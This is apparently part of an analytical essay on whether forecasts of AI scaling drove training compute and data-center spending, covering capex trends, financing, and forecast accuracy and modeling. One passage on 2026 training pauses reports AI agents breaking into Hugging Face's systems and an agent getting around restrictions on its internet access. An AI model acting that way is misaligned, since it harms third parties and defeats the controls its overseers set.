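Growth in training compute shows no sign of speeding up after ChatGPT either. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 and, on Epoch AI's estimate, 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 but had finished training before ChatGPT came out. Compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between the two models. The largest known training run since then is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, compute grew about fourfold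 a year. Comparing single models is crude, and developers have stopped disclosing the compute behind many of their largest systems, but a large acceleration would probably still show up.

The best reply is that a constant growth rate becomes harder to sustain as the sums increase. A research manager can approve an increase from $1 million to $2.4 million, but an increase from $400 million to nearly $1 billion needs a board's approval and probably outside investors. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers before 2018 could grow quickly because their experiments were small relative to the computing power already available. Experiments beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Without the scaling laws, growth might then have slowed much more than it did.

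This reply may be correct, but the trend can't confirm it. The lack of faster growth after 2020 can't be evidence that the papers raised spending if faster growth would have counted as evidence too. The compute record counts against the claim that scaling forecasts started or accelerated the growth of training runs, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts helped sustain that growth.

### Capex after ChatGPT

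Capex did accelerate. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' spending at $155 billion in 2022, which implies growth of about 26 percent a year from Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for 2020. Epoch AI found growth of about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It also found that the computing capacity chipmakers added worldwide each quarter rose about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

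These figures are consistent with a response to ChatGPT, but they don't separate its effect from other causes. Epoch AI chose GPT-4's release as the starting point for its capex trend, so the trend by itself can't show that growth changed then. The comparison with 2020–2022 is also imperfect, because Amazon's spending in those years included warehouses for pandemic shoppers. The 2023 surge in capacity coincided with the arrival of Nvidia's much faster H100 chip. A new data center usually takes a year or two to build, so some of the 2023 spending must have followed decisions companies made before ChatGPT.

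Capital spending could accelerate without training compute accelerating too, because the largest training runs use only a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run uses about 2.5 percent of installed capacity while it is under way. By 2025, even OpenAI was splitting its compute about equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

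ChatGPT was also a working product with customers, so a jump in capex after its release is evidence for a positive feedback strength b but provides little evidence about the publication effect k.

### Whether spending came before revenue

Sales to customers did not pay for the boom at the start, so forecasts could have helped justify the early spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost nearly 30 times as much.

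OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue has since grown much faster than capex. At the start of 2025, it was running at $6.5 billion a year, or about 1.6 percent of the five companies' capex that year. The annual rate was $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, and the August rate is about 13 percent of the capex forecast for 2026. These percentages are not returns on the investment, since the data centers will last for years and also serve other customers. The combined revenue is also a little inflated, because Anthropic reports the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI reports only its share.

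Spending therefore came well before revenue, so customers' payments can't explain the early training runs. The people who paid for GPT-4 must have expected something from it. But railroad companies also laid track before they sold tickets, and the order of events doesn't show whether investors' expectations came from a scaling law, from trying GPT-3, or from a software company's ordinary hope that users will eventually pay.

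### Whether early believers spent early

If belief in scaling drove spending, the organizations that accepted it first should have scaled up first. OpenAI's record gives this some support. Its researchers published the scaling law earlier in the same year that it introduced GPT-3, then the largest model by training compute.

Growth rates give less support to the idea that belief in scaling drove the spending. Up to May 2024, the training compute of OpenAI's top models grew about fivefold a year, as did Google DeepMind's, whose record starts in 2012. Meta's grew about sevenfold, even though Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for most of that time, publicly doubted that larger language models would lead to human-level intelligence. The estimate for OpenAI is compatible with anything from threefold to tenfold growth, so the companies can't be ranked with confidence. Still, compute doesn't seem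 to have grown more slowly where scaling was doubted.

Anthropic is a useful case because several of its founders had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic was using as much computing power as 1.19 million H100 chips, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI, which Musk founded as xAI in 2023, was already at 615,000. Anthropic had the earliest reason to believe in scaling but for years had less money than its rivals, while Google and Musk could pay for large clusters as soon as they wanted them. These differences in wealth make it hard to see what effect belief in scaling had on spending.

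### Cheaper chips and cash-rich companies

Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in compute for frontier training runs since 2018, measured on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from using more chips for longer, which costs more money. Epoch AI found that chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year over that period, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold.

Cheaper compute can also lead developers to spend more, because it makes larger projects worthwhile. To see how strong this effect would have to be, take Cottier and colleagues' assumption that a dollar buys about 1.38 times as much compute each year. If spending on a frontier run rises 2.4-fold, the amount of compute rises by

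2.4 × 1.38 ≈ 3.3 times.

For falling prices to explain all of that, each 1 percent fall in price would have to raise the amount of compute by about 3.7 percent. Demand for a new technology can be that responsive, but something must have made developers so eager for more compute. The most obvious explanation is that larger models worked better, as the scaling laws described and as anyone training them could see.

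The technology companies' wealth better explains how spending could grow so fast. In 2020 the five companies had $155 billion of operating cash flow left after capex, and in 2025 they had more than $187 billion left, even though capex had quadrupled. They could pay for the expansion without persuading a bank or a new shareholder that AI would transform the economy. Their wealth doesn't explain why they chose data centers over dividends or acquisitions.

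That explanation has weakened in 2026. Epoch AI found that capex was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow 23 percent, and projected that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter. In that quarter, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) of −$45.2 billion, compared with $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting. The companies had already begun to borrow, and their bond sales passed $100 billion in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Alphabet has since raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Lenders and new shareholders now have to believe in the returns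 too, so published forecasts could matter more to capex than they did in 2023.

### Rivalry

Companies may also be spending to defend businesses they already have. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reported in October 2026 that AI answers were making Google Search less profitable and that Alphabet's advertising sales had grown at their slowest pace in five quarters. Alphabet still kept its plan to spend up to $205 billion, and its shares then lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day.

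An executive who sees customers moving to a rival's chatbot has reason to build one, regardless of what anyone predicts about the next decade. Microsoft's 2019 email about Google shows the same motive before the boom. Of the rival explanations, competition best accounts for companies that keep spending while their shareholders object.

Rivalry is compatible with a publication effect and can spread it. Suppose a forecast persuades one company to double its budget. A competitor that thinks the forecast is nonsense may still match the increase to avoid being left behind. The companies also publish their own forecasts as capex guidance. Between January and July 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon raised its guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion, Alphabet from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $130–145 billion. They may have been reacting to one another's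 announcements or to the same shortage of capacity, and the totals don't show which.

### Customers and circular financing

Customer demand is now the most convincing alternative to forecasts as an explanation for the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure sales rose 48 percent from a year earlier, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. A company with more paying customers than it can serve has reason to order more chips whether or not it believes predictions about superintelligence.

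But some of the demand comes from companies spending their suppliers' money. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that chip designers, cloud companies, AI laboratories and data-center operators increasingly own stakes in one another and depend on one another's contracts. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they rent computers from cloud companies that can borrow more easily.

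Meta, for example, recently announced plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the backing of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. All three design AI chips, which Meta needs for its data centers. Part of the money they help Meta raise can therefore return to them as chip sales. Higher sales support their share prices and put them in a better position to help the next customer.

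Suppose a chipmaker bought $5 billion of a customer's securities and the customer then ordered $20 billion of its chips. A quarter of the money for the order would have come from the seller. If the chipmaker guaranteed the securities instead, it would pay nothing at first but would lose money if the customer couldn't repay. In both cases the customer would get real chips, which may well earn a profit. But the order would partly reflect the chipmaker's own optimism, so it wouldn't be independent proof of demand.

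Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI worked similarly, since some of the money came back to Microsoft as payment for its Azure cloud service. These arrangements make it easier for expectations to influence spending, because a supplier that believes in future demand helps create present orders. They can also spread a loss of confidence from one company to all the others.

Circular deals can't explain most of the laboratories' own revenue. OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and most businesses that pay for Claude or GPT don't supply the laboratories. Circular deals are a more serious problem for orders of chips and cloud capacity, where a few companies do much of the buying.

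### Lead times, power and debt

Large projects take longer to build, which could slow spending even if everyone remains optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a new model and releasing it. A developer can rent up to $30 million of GPUs almost immediately. A $3 billion investment may require a new data center, which takes one to two years to build, and a $300 billion investment may require new chip factories, which take four or five. As projects grow, investors wait longer to learn whether the last increase paid off.

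In mid-2025, OpenAI had access to more than $15 billion of computers. If the growth trend at that time continued, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to allow for longer lead times. It acknowledged that the delay could be smaller, since xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days. Laboratories can also keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by using a larger share of their existing computers for them.

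So far OpenAI's spending hasn't slowed. Epoch AI had estimated that it was growing about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its compute budget in 2026, to about $50 billion. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because companies can sign contracts long before a shortage of power or chips delays delivery.

Such delays are already affecting capex. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its capex guidance by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Van Nieuwerburgh describes access to reliable electricity as the main constraint in many places, because permits and grid connections can take several years. A campus that draws 200 megawatts uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes and costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

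A limit on the length of training runs could increase spending. Epoch AI expects that by around 2027 developers will no longer benefit from making runs longer, because those who train a model for more than nine months lose the chance to use newer methods and chips. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute. To keep compute growing at the same rate without them, developers would have to increase the number of chips about 2.6-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

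Debt constrains expansion more directly, because companies must repay it even if AI revenue is lower than expected. OpenAI has reportedly lowered the valuation it is seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion and cut its fundraising goal by $10 billion, to about $20 billion. Observer links these reductions to falling technology shares and investors' worries about the scale of AI spending.

### The 2026 pauses and calls to slow down

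AI progress can also reduce spending by making developers or governments more cautious. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The same month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on the industry to coordinate on slower progress.

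Only the essay could have made its own prediction fail by being published. OpenAI stopped training because of what its systems had done. This is negative feedback from capability to compute, and it would lower b.

The capex figures show no self-defeating effect through October. The four companies' combined guidance was $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion after the pauses and Amodei's essay. Microsoft's late deliveries explain the reduction at the top of the range, and Meta raised the bottom of its own range by $5 billion. Investors sold technology shares that month, but the reported reason was doubt about profits, not fear of dangerous systems. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was not cutting back either, although it told investors in its prospectus that the business could create "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its updated filing showed nearly $900 billion of commitments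 for computing and infrastructure, compared with the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz had counted earlier.

Like the Citrini scenario, such a warning may even attract capital. But a few weeks is too short to rule out a negative effect. By October the companies had spent most of their 2026 budgets, and a laboratory that pauses training still has to pay for its computers, which it can use to serve customers. If the warnings do reduce spending, the reduction should appear first in new contracts and 2027 budgets. Bank of America estimates that capex could reach $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

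## How forecasts of AI spending compared with what was spent

Comparing old forecasts of AI spending with what was spent is another way to test for feedback. A forecast that assumes spending will follow a fixed path will be too low if companies spend more because AI systems turn out better than expected. It will also be too low if the forecaster didn't know how much companies were already spending. An error is therefore evidence of feedback only to the extent that simpler mistakes don't explain it.

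Cotra in 2020 and the participants in a forecasting tournament in 2022 both forecast the cost of the largest training run. Cotra's figure was almost 30 times the tournament's and came much closer to the actual cost.

### Cotra's billion-dollar training run

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars, or $300 million in her conservative case. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out the reasoning in Cotra's report. Cotra guessed that by 2020 some company had spent $2–8 million training a model it hadn't released. Reaching $1 billion by 2025 would mean doubling that spending about every six months. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford.

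She also thought that enthusiasm for deep learning would let several companies spend a few hundred million dollars on a training run, even if they had only promising research results or modest commercial value to show for it. This reasoning supports her conservative figure better than her main one.

For the years after 2025, Cotra started from what a company could afford if it had a chance of building a transformative system:

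- At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash.
- Large technology companies were worth about ten times their cash, and Cotra thought one might borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value, or $100–500 billion.
- A company could therefore spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a single AI project by about 2040.
- The whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as the computing for its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

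Growing from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra described this as a doubling about every two years, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years for the whole period after 2025. Cotra also capped the cost of a run at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6 percent over its four peak years. In her forecast, spending would eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year.

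Epoch AI describes willingness to spend in this model as an extension of existing trends. That description fits her forecast up to 2025, but her later figures depend much more on corporate wealth and on the incentive to build a transformative system.

Cotra assumed that investors would respond to progress. She expected AI companies to attract more investment and borrow more easily "in the worlds where AI progress continues", and thought other technology companies might join them if AI kept looking lucrative. She made a similar assumption when estimating how much computing a transformative system would need. She told Filan that she had given less weight to the cheapest possibilities because someone would probably have trained such a system already if it cost only $1 million.

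But she used the response to argue for her numbers, and the model didn't calculate it. She entered the starting cost, the doubling time and the cap as single values. Her headline range came mainly from uncertainty about the computing needed to train a transformative system, which she allowed to vary over about 22 orders of magnitude. The range therefore didn't include uncertainty about spending, although she published separate conservative and aggressive cases. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized the model for using single values for important inputs such as hardware prices and algorithmic progress, which he thought made it overconfident.

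### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on threats to humanity. Among other things, the institute asked them how much a developer would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

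About 30 superforecasters answered, and their median for 2024 was $35 million. The medians of their 5th and 95th percentile estimates were $10 million and $70 million. They expected slow growth afterwards, doubling about every 8.4 years. At that rate the largest run of 2050 would cost around $300 million, the same as Cotra's conservative figure for 2025.

The teams explained their low forecasts in written summaries, which Hadshar quotes. One team said that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another pointed out that if the growth OpenAI reported in 2018 had continued, the largest run of 2021 would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, but GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Forecasters also noted that Meta and Google were cutting costs.

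DeepMind's Chinchilla paper favored training on more text over building larger models. Some readers concluded that a shortage of text would keep the next models small, and one team predicted that GPT-4 wouldn't be much larger than Chinchilla. In this case, a scaling law lowered its readers' forecasts of spending. Chinchilla's results could equally have encouraged spending, since they showed developers how to get more from each dollar.

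A few participants considered feedback. One team argued that developers would spend more as AI created more value, and one forecaster imagined an economic explosion that would allow almost unlimited spending. Most of the low forecasts instead came from applying a modest multiplier to what the forecasters believed a large run already cost.

The forecasters disagreed with Cotra partly because she was answering a different question. Her path after 2025 assumed that companies saw a real chance of building a transformative system. The tournament asked what companies would spend, without making that assumption, and the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at only 3.75 percent. The tournament's definition of transformative AI required world economic output to grow more than 15 percent in a year. People who expect little from AI have good reason to expect little spending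 on it, so their low spending forecasts are compatible with spending responding strongly to progress.

With Cotra's inputs, her model gave a chance of about 46 percent that a developer could afford to train a transformative system by 2050. When Hadshar and the institute replaced her figures for spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' medians, the chance fell to about 20 percent, and the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The growth of spending after 2025 accounted for more of the difference than any other input they replaced.

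### The verdict on each cost basis

The accuracy of Cotra's forecast for 2025 depends on how one measures the cost of a training run. The largest known run that year was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, released 28 months earlier. If a dollar bought 1.38 times as much compute each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, it bought about 2.1 times as much by the time of Grok 4, which should then have cost nearly 12 times as much as GPT-4.

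| Cost basis | GPT-4 | Grok 4, scaled from GPT-4 | Cotra's $1bn for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and electricity | $40m | $470m | About twice too high |
| Cloud rental | $80m | $940m | About right |
| Buying the hardware | $800m | $9.4bn | About nine times too low |

These are rough estimates. The purchase cost would be lower if xAI trained for longer than OpenAI, since it would have needed fewer chips. US prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2020 and 2025, so the rental figure is closer to $760 million in the 2020 dollars that Cotra used.

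Cloud rental is the fairest basis for judging her original forecast, because she based it on the rental price of an Nvidia V100 chip, about $1 an hour. In 2022 she noted that large companies paid a third to a half of that. At those lower prices, the result is closer to the amortized case, and her forecast is too high by about a factor of two. At either price, the estimate for Grok 4 falls between her conservative figure and her main one.

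Cotra's forecast had looked much worse in 2023, when Hadshar found that it was more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far. In August 2022, Cotra had thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was "a little less likely" because of a market downturn that had hit technology companies hard. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the fall in share prices was a poor indicator of what the leading developer was doing.

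In August 2023, Amodei suggested that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The accuracy of this forecast also depends on how cost is measured. The figure is close to the estimated cost of buying the hardware for Grok 4, but more than ten times the cost of renting it. Someone could therefore use the purchase cost to defend Amodei's forecast and criticize Cotra's.

The superforecasters' forecast for 2024 was too low on either an amortized or a rental basis. GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million was within their range, and its rental cost of $80 million was above it. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025 and must have trained mostly in 2024. That is more than 11 times the superforecasters' median and almost six times the top of their range.

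### How much of the error was feedback

OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, but it had trained the model before the tournament closed on October 31, 2022, so some of what the forecasters got wrong had already happened.

A rough calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose the superforecasters all started from the $10 million that one team gave as the current cost of a large run. Their median of $35 million then implies 3.5-fold growth by the end of 2024. At rental prices, the largest run had really cost about $80 million, and growth from there to GPT-4.5's $400 million was fivefold:

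forecast = $10 million × 3.5 = $35 million

outcome = $80 million × 5 = $400 million.

The outcome was 11.4 times the forecast. The wrong starting point accounts for a factor of 8 and the wrong growth rate for a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, 85 percent of the error came from not knowing what developers had already spent. If GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million is the better comparison for the GPT-4.5 estimate, the factors are 4 and 2.9, and the wrong starting point still accounts for 57 percent of the error.

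Even the error in growth need not have come from new feedback. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a forecaster who knew that GPT-4 had cost $80 million to train would have predicted about $460 million two years later, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.5. A forecaster who started from $40 million would have predicted $230 million. The GPT-4.5 estimate is 1.7 times that, a difference that could reflect feedback after ChatGPT but is also well within the uncertainty of the cost estimates.

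However, a forecaster who hadn't heard of GPT-4 had missed feedback that had already happened. GPT-4 was expensive partly because GPT-3 had worked and Microsoft had become willing to pay for larger models. The calculation therefore puts a limit only on feedback after October 2022.

The secrecy around GPT-4 doesn't fully explain the error either, because Microsoft had announced its $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was $35 million. The tournament's experts tended to be about ten times closer to Cotra's inputs than the superforecasters were. Few of those experts specialized in AI, so it is hard to say whether they knew more about current spending or expected more growth.

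Cotra's forecast has less error that feedback could explain. It was nearly right at rental prices and too high on the amortized basis. Unmodeled feedback that raised spending should have made it too low. But her figure already assumed that enthusiasm for AI would bring in money, so its accuracy is evidence against a large response beyond the one she expected, and only weak evidence about the expected response itself.

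Her accuracy also does not show that publishing the forecast helped make it true. The documents about Microsoft's investments contain no sign that its executives relied on the forecast. The tournament is no better a test of the publication effect k, because developers had already trained or planned many of the relevant models before the results came out.

### Crox's report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach with a model in which AI speeds up its own development. John Crox checked Davidson's model in 2025, and Scott Alexander uses that comparison in his Astral Codex Ten essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to examine why Cotra's timeline now looks too long. Alexander concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending growth and hardware prices, but far off on algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing developers need each year to reach the same performance.

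The error about algorithmic efficiency is the strongest evidence against the idea that ignoring feedback in spending ruined these forecasts. Cotra and Davidson expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's data showed a gain of about 200 percent, or a threefold improvement. Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any other main part of the model, and she relied mainly on a study of image recognition.

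Effective compute is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. According to the essay, Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, about three times as fast. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 (3.0 / 1.3) of that difference. Spending, hardware prices and longer training runs together account for the remaining factor of about 1.3. Cotra and Davidson had left out longer training runs. On these numbers, at least three-quarters of the error came from algorithms.

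The spending forecasts were not very close. Davidson's original settings had spending on training growing about 1.9-fold a year at first, while Crox used 2.5-fold, a difference that produces a fourfold gap in spending over five years. Cotra forecast slower growth, with spending doubling every 2 to 2.5 years (1.3- to 1.4-fold a year), but she meant this for the period after 2025, when the sums would already be very large. It is too early to judge that part of her forecast.

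Alexander also overstates how much the corrected growth rates changed the timeline. He reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. Crox found that those numbers alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also lowered his estimate of the computing needed for full automation, because he judged that existing systems could already do a small share of AI research.

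Algorithmic progress depends partly on spending, because companies also pay for researchers and the computers they use in experiments. Money that investors supplied after earlier successes may therefore have funded some of the unexpected progress. The report card measures how quickly algorithms improved, but not how much of the improvement was due to that money.

### Accuracy on other questions

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

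The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Training costs change much faster, but someone who knew that GPT-4 had cost $80 million and predicted no change would still have come closer to $400 million than the superforecasters' median did.

To extend a trend, a forecaster also has to choose the right period and measure, which is much easier after the outcome is known. The tournament team that applied OpenAI's 2018 trend to costs saw how far the trend had overshot by 2021, and later analysis of more data found that compute was growing about fourfold a year, not tenfold.

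The same people also underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts in the field had given 24.6 percent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

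Feedback would explain why forecasters underestimated both AI progress and spending, since better systems would have attracted more money than they expected. Unexpectedly large budgets could also have produced better systems, or the forecasters may have known too little about AI to judge either one. A general bias against new technology is a less likely explanation, because they were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

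### Analysts' forecasts of capex

Stock-market analysts follow company budgets more closely than the tournament's participants did, but they also underestimated AI spending. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to increase capex by about 20 percent on average. The actual increase was more than 50 percent in both years. Wachter and Wachter calculated that capex at five large companies rose 69 percent in 2025. At that rate, spending would have been about 40 percent higher than the analysts' growth rate implied.

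The forecast for 2026 was also too low. When Goldman Sachs published its review, analysts expected $527 billion of capex for the year. By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend $720–740 billion.

Analysts could read the companies' accounts and question their executives every quarter, so unlike the superforecasters, they knew about current spending. But they may have relied too much on the companies' own plans, which were also too low. Alphabet, for example, spent 21 percent more in 2025 than it had announced that February. Its managers knew their budget when they announced it, so either they deliberately announced a low figure or something changed their plans during the year.

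This makes the capex errors better evidence of a response to events than the tournament's error. Rising customer demand could have caused the response, which would support a positive feedback strength b. The cause could also have been a rival's larger budget, or higher chip and memory prices, which would raise spending without adding computing power.

The errors are also evidence against a strong influence of analysts' forecasts on spending. If companies had tried to keep their budgets near the published average, spending should have stayed closer to it. Instead, they far exceeded it in 2024 and 2025 and planned to do so again in 2026. Higher forecasts might still have led them to spend even more. Executives may also pay more attention to a rival's budget or a prediction of AI progress than to an analyst's estimate of their own spending.

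## What independent inputs do to a Monte Carlo range

Cotra entered spending as a single value, so her Monte Carlo range left out uncertainty about spending. A modeler can fix that by drawing spending from a range, but must then decide whether the draw should depend on the other inputs. Drawing every input independently is simplest, but if spending responds to AI progress, the result can be wrong even when the range for each input is right.

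### A five-year example

Suppose a modeler wants to forecast how much the effective compute of the largest training run will grow over five years. It grows when developers spend more, when a dollar buys more FLOP, and when better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. These factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add:

total growth = spending + hardware + algorithms.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, adds growth rates in the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the uncertainty about each term is a bell curve around its median, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude for spending, 0.2 for hardware and 0.6 for algorithms.

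If the modeler draws the inputs independently, the squares of the standard deviations add, and the standard deviation of the total is

√(0.5² + 0.2² + 0.6²) = √0.65 ≈ 0.81.

Ninety percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its median, so the 90 percent range extends 1.33 orders of magnitude on either side of the median. The 95th percentile is therefore about 21 times the median.

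That is much narrower than the three inputs' own ranges added together. Spending has a 90 percent range of ±0.82, hardware ±0.33 and algorithms ±0.99, which add up to ±2.14, or about 138 times the median at the upper end. When the inputs are drawn independently, a very high figure for spending usually comes with an ordinary one for algorithms, so the total rarely reaches that combined range's limits.

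### Correlated inputs

Spending and algorithms could easily rise together, since investors' money also pays for research and better algorithms may attract more investors. A correlation of 0.6 between the two adds 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the 0.65 under the square root. The standard deviation rises to about 1.00 and the range to ±1.65, so the 95th percentile is about 45 times the median.

The correlation could also be negative. Some investors who sold Nvidia shares after DeepSeek's release seem to have thought that better algorithms would reduce the need for chips. With a correlation of −0.6, the range shrinks to ±0.89 and the 95th percentile falls to about 8 times the median.

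Henke (2024), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, warns of the same problem in estimates of project costs and notes that the error from a wrong correlation generally grows with distance from the 50 percent level. In the AI example, the median is the same whether the correlation is 0 or 0.6, but the chance of beating it by at least 1.5 orders of magnitude is about 3 percent with independent draws and 7 percent with correlated ones. For 2 orders of magnitude, the chances are 0.7 and 2.3 percent. Wrongly assuming independence therefore misleads readers more about the odds of very fast progress than about the central estimate.

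A modeler can correlate two inputs without changing the range of either. In a method Iman and Conover invented in 1982, she draws, say, 10,000 values for spending and 10,000 for algorithms as usual, then reorders the lists so that high values of one tend to be paired with high values of the other. Vose Software's *Rank order correlation and correlation matrices* gives the example of mortgage rates, which are low only when interest rates are low.

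Clemen and Reilly (1999) describe a more general tool, the copula, which is a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. In their example, a single number sets the strength of the dependence between two inputs, which become independent as that number approaches zero. Independence is one setting among many, so a modeler needs a reason to choose it, just as she would for a correlation of 0.6.

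A correlation doesn't show why two inputs move together. If a government capped spending on training runs, algorithmic progress might slow because laboratories had less money for experiments, or it might continue as before because a third factor had been driving both spending and progress. The past correlation is consistent with either outcome.

### Feedback from progress to spending

Feedback is a more specific assumption. Let T be the amount by which total growth exceeds its median. Let S, H and A be the amounts by which spending, hardware and algorithms would exceed their medians if spending didn't respond to progress. With feedback strength b, spending changes by a further bT, so

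T = S + H + A + bT

T = (S + H + A) / (1 − b).

Feedback therefore multiplies every deviation by 1 / (1 − b). If b is 0.3, a breakthrough worth one order of magnitude of progress raises spending by 0.3 orders of magnitude. That spending adds another 0.3 of progress, which raises spending by another 0.09, and so on, with total progress approaching 1.43 orders of magnitude. The algebra is the same as for a self-confirming forecast, with b in place of k.

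| Assumption | Standard deviation | 90% range | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inputs | 0.81 | ±1.33 | 21 |
| Correlation of 0.6 between spending and algorithms | 1.00 | ±1.65 | 45 |
| Feedback, b = 0.3 | 1.15 | ±1.89 | 78 |
| Feedback, b = −0.3 | 0.62 | ±1.02 | 10 |

If b is negative, spending offsets part of any surprise. So a modeler who ignores feedback may publish a range that is too narrow or too wide, and can't tell which without knowing the sign of b.

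The formula assumes that spending has time to respond fully. Data centers take time to build, so perhaps only the first round of the response would happen within five years. A b of 0.3 would then multiply deviations by 1.3 instead of 1.43, and the range would be ±1.72. The formula also breaks down as b approaches 1, just as the formula for a self-confirming forecast does as k approaches 1.

The median stays the same in all four rows because spending responds only to progress above or below the expected path. If the modeler had chosen her median assuming that spending wouldn't respond to progress at all, feedback would move the median too. With b at 0.3, expected growth of 3 orders of magnitude would become 3 / 0.7, or about 4.3.

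Assumptions about feedback have changed the central estimates of real forecasts. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027* did. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before then. That feedback works through research, but an error in the strength of feedback through investors' budgets would shift a forecast in the same way.

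### Two spending regimes

Spending may also respond abruptly. Suppose it grows 1.3-fold a year if AI stays below a wake-up threshold and 2.5-fold a year if AI has passed it. The first rate is close to Cotra's forecast for the years after 2025, and the second is close to the figure Crox used when he checked Davidson's model. Over five years, spending grows 3.7-fold at the first rate and 98-fold at the second.

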